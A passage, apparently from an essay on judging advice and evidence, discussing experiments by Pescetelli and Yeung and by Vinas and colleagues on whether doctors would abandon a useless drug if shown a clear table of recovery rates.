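Doctors would not necessarily act on an audit. Pescetelli and Yeung told participants their own overall accuracy after each set of rounds but gave them no such summary for the advisers. Vinas and colleagues showed doctors one recovery at a time. Neither team tested whether a clear table of results would change anyone's mind. The doctors in the second experiment might have stopped using a useless drug if they had seen that 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it, or they might have gone on trusting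 the label, especially if their colleagues did.
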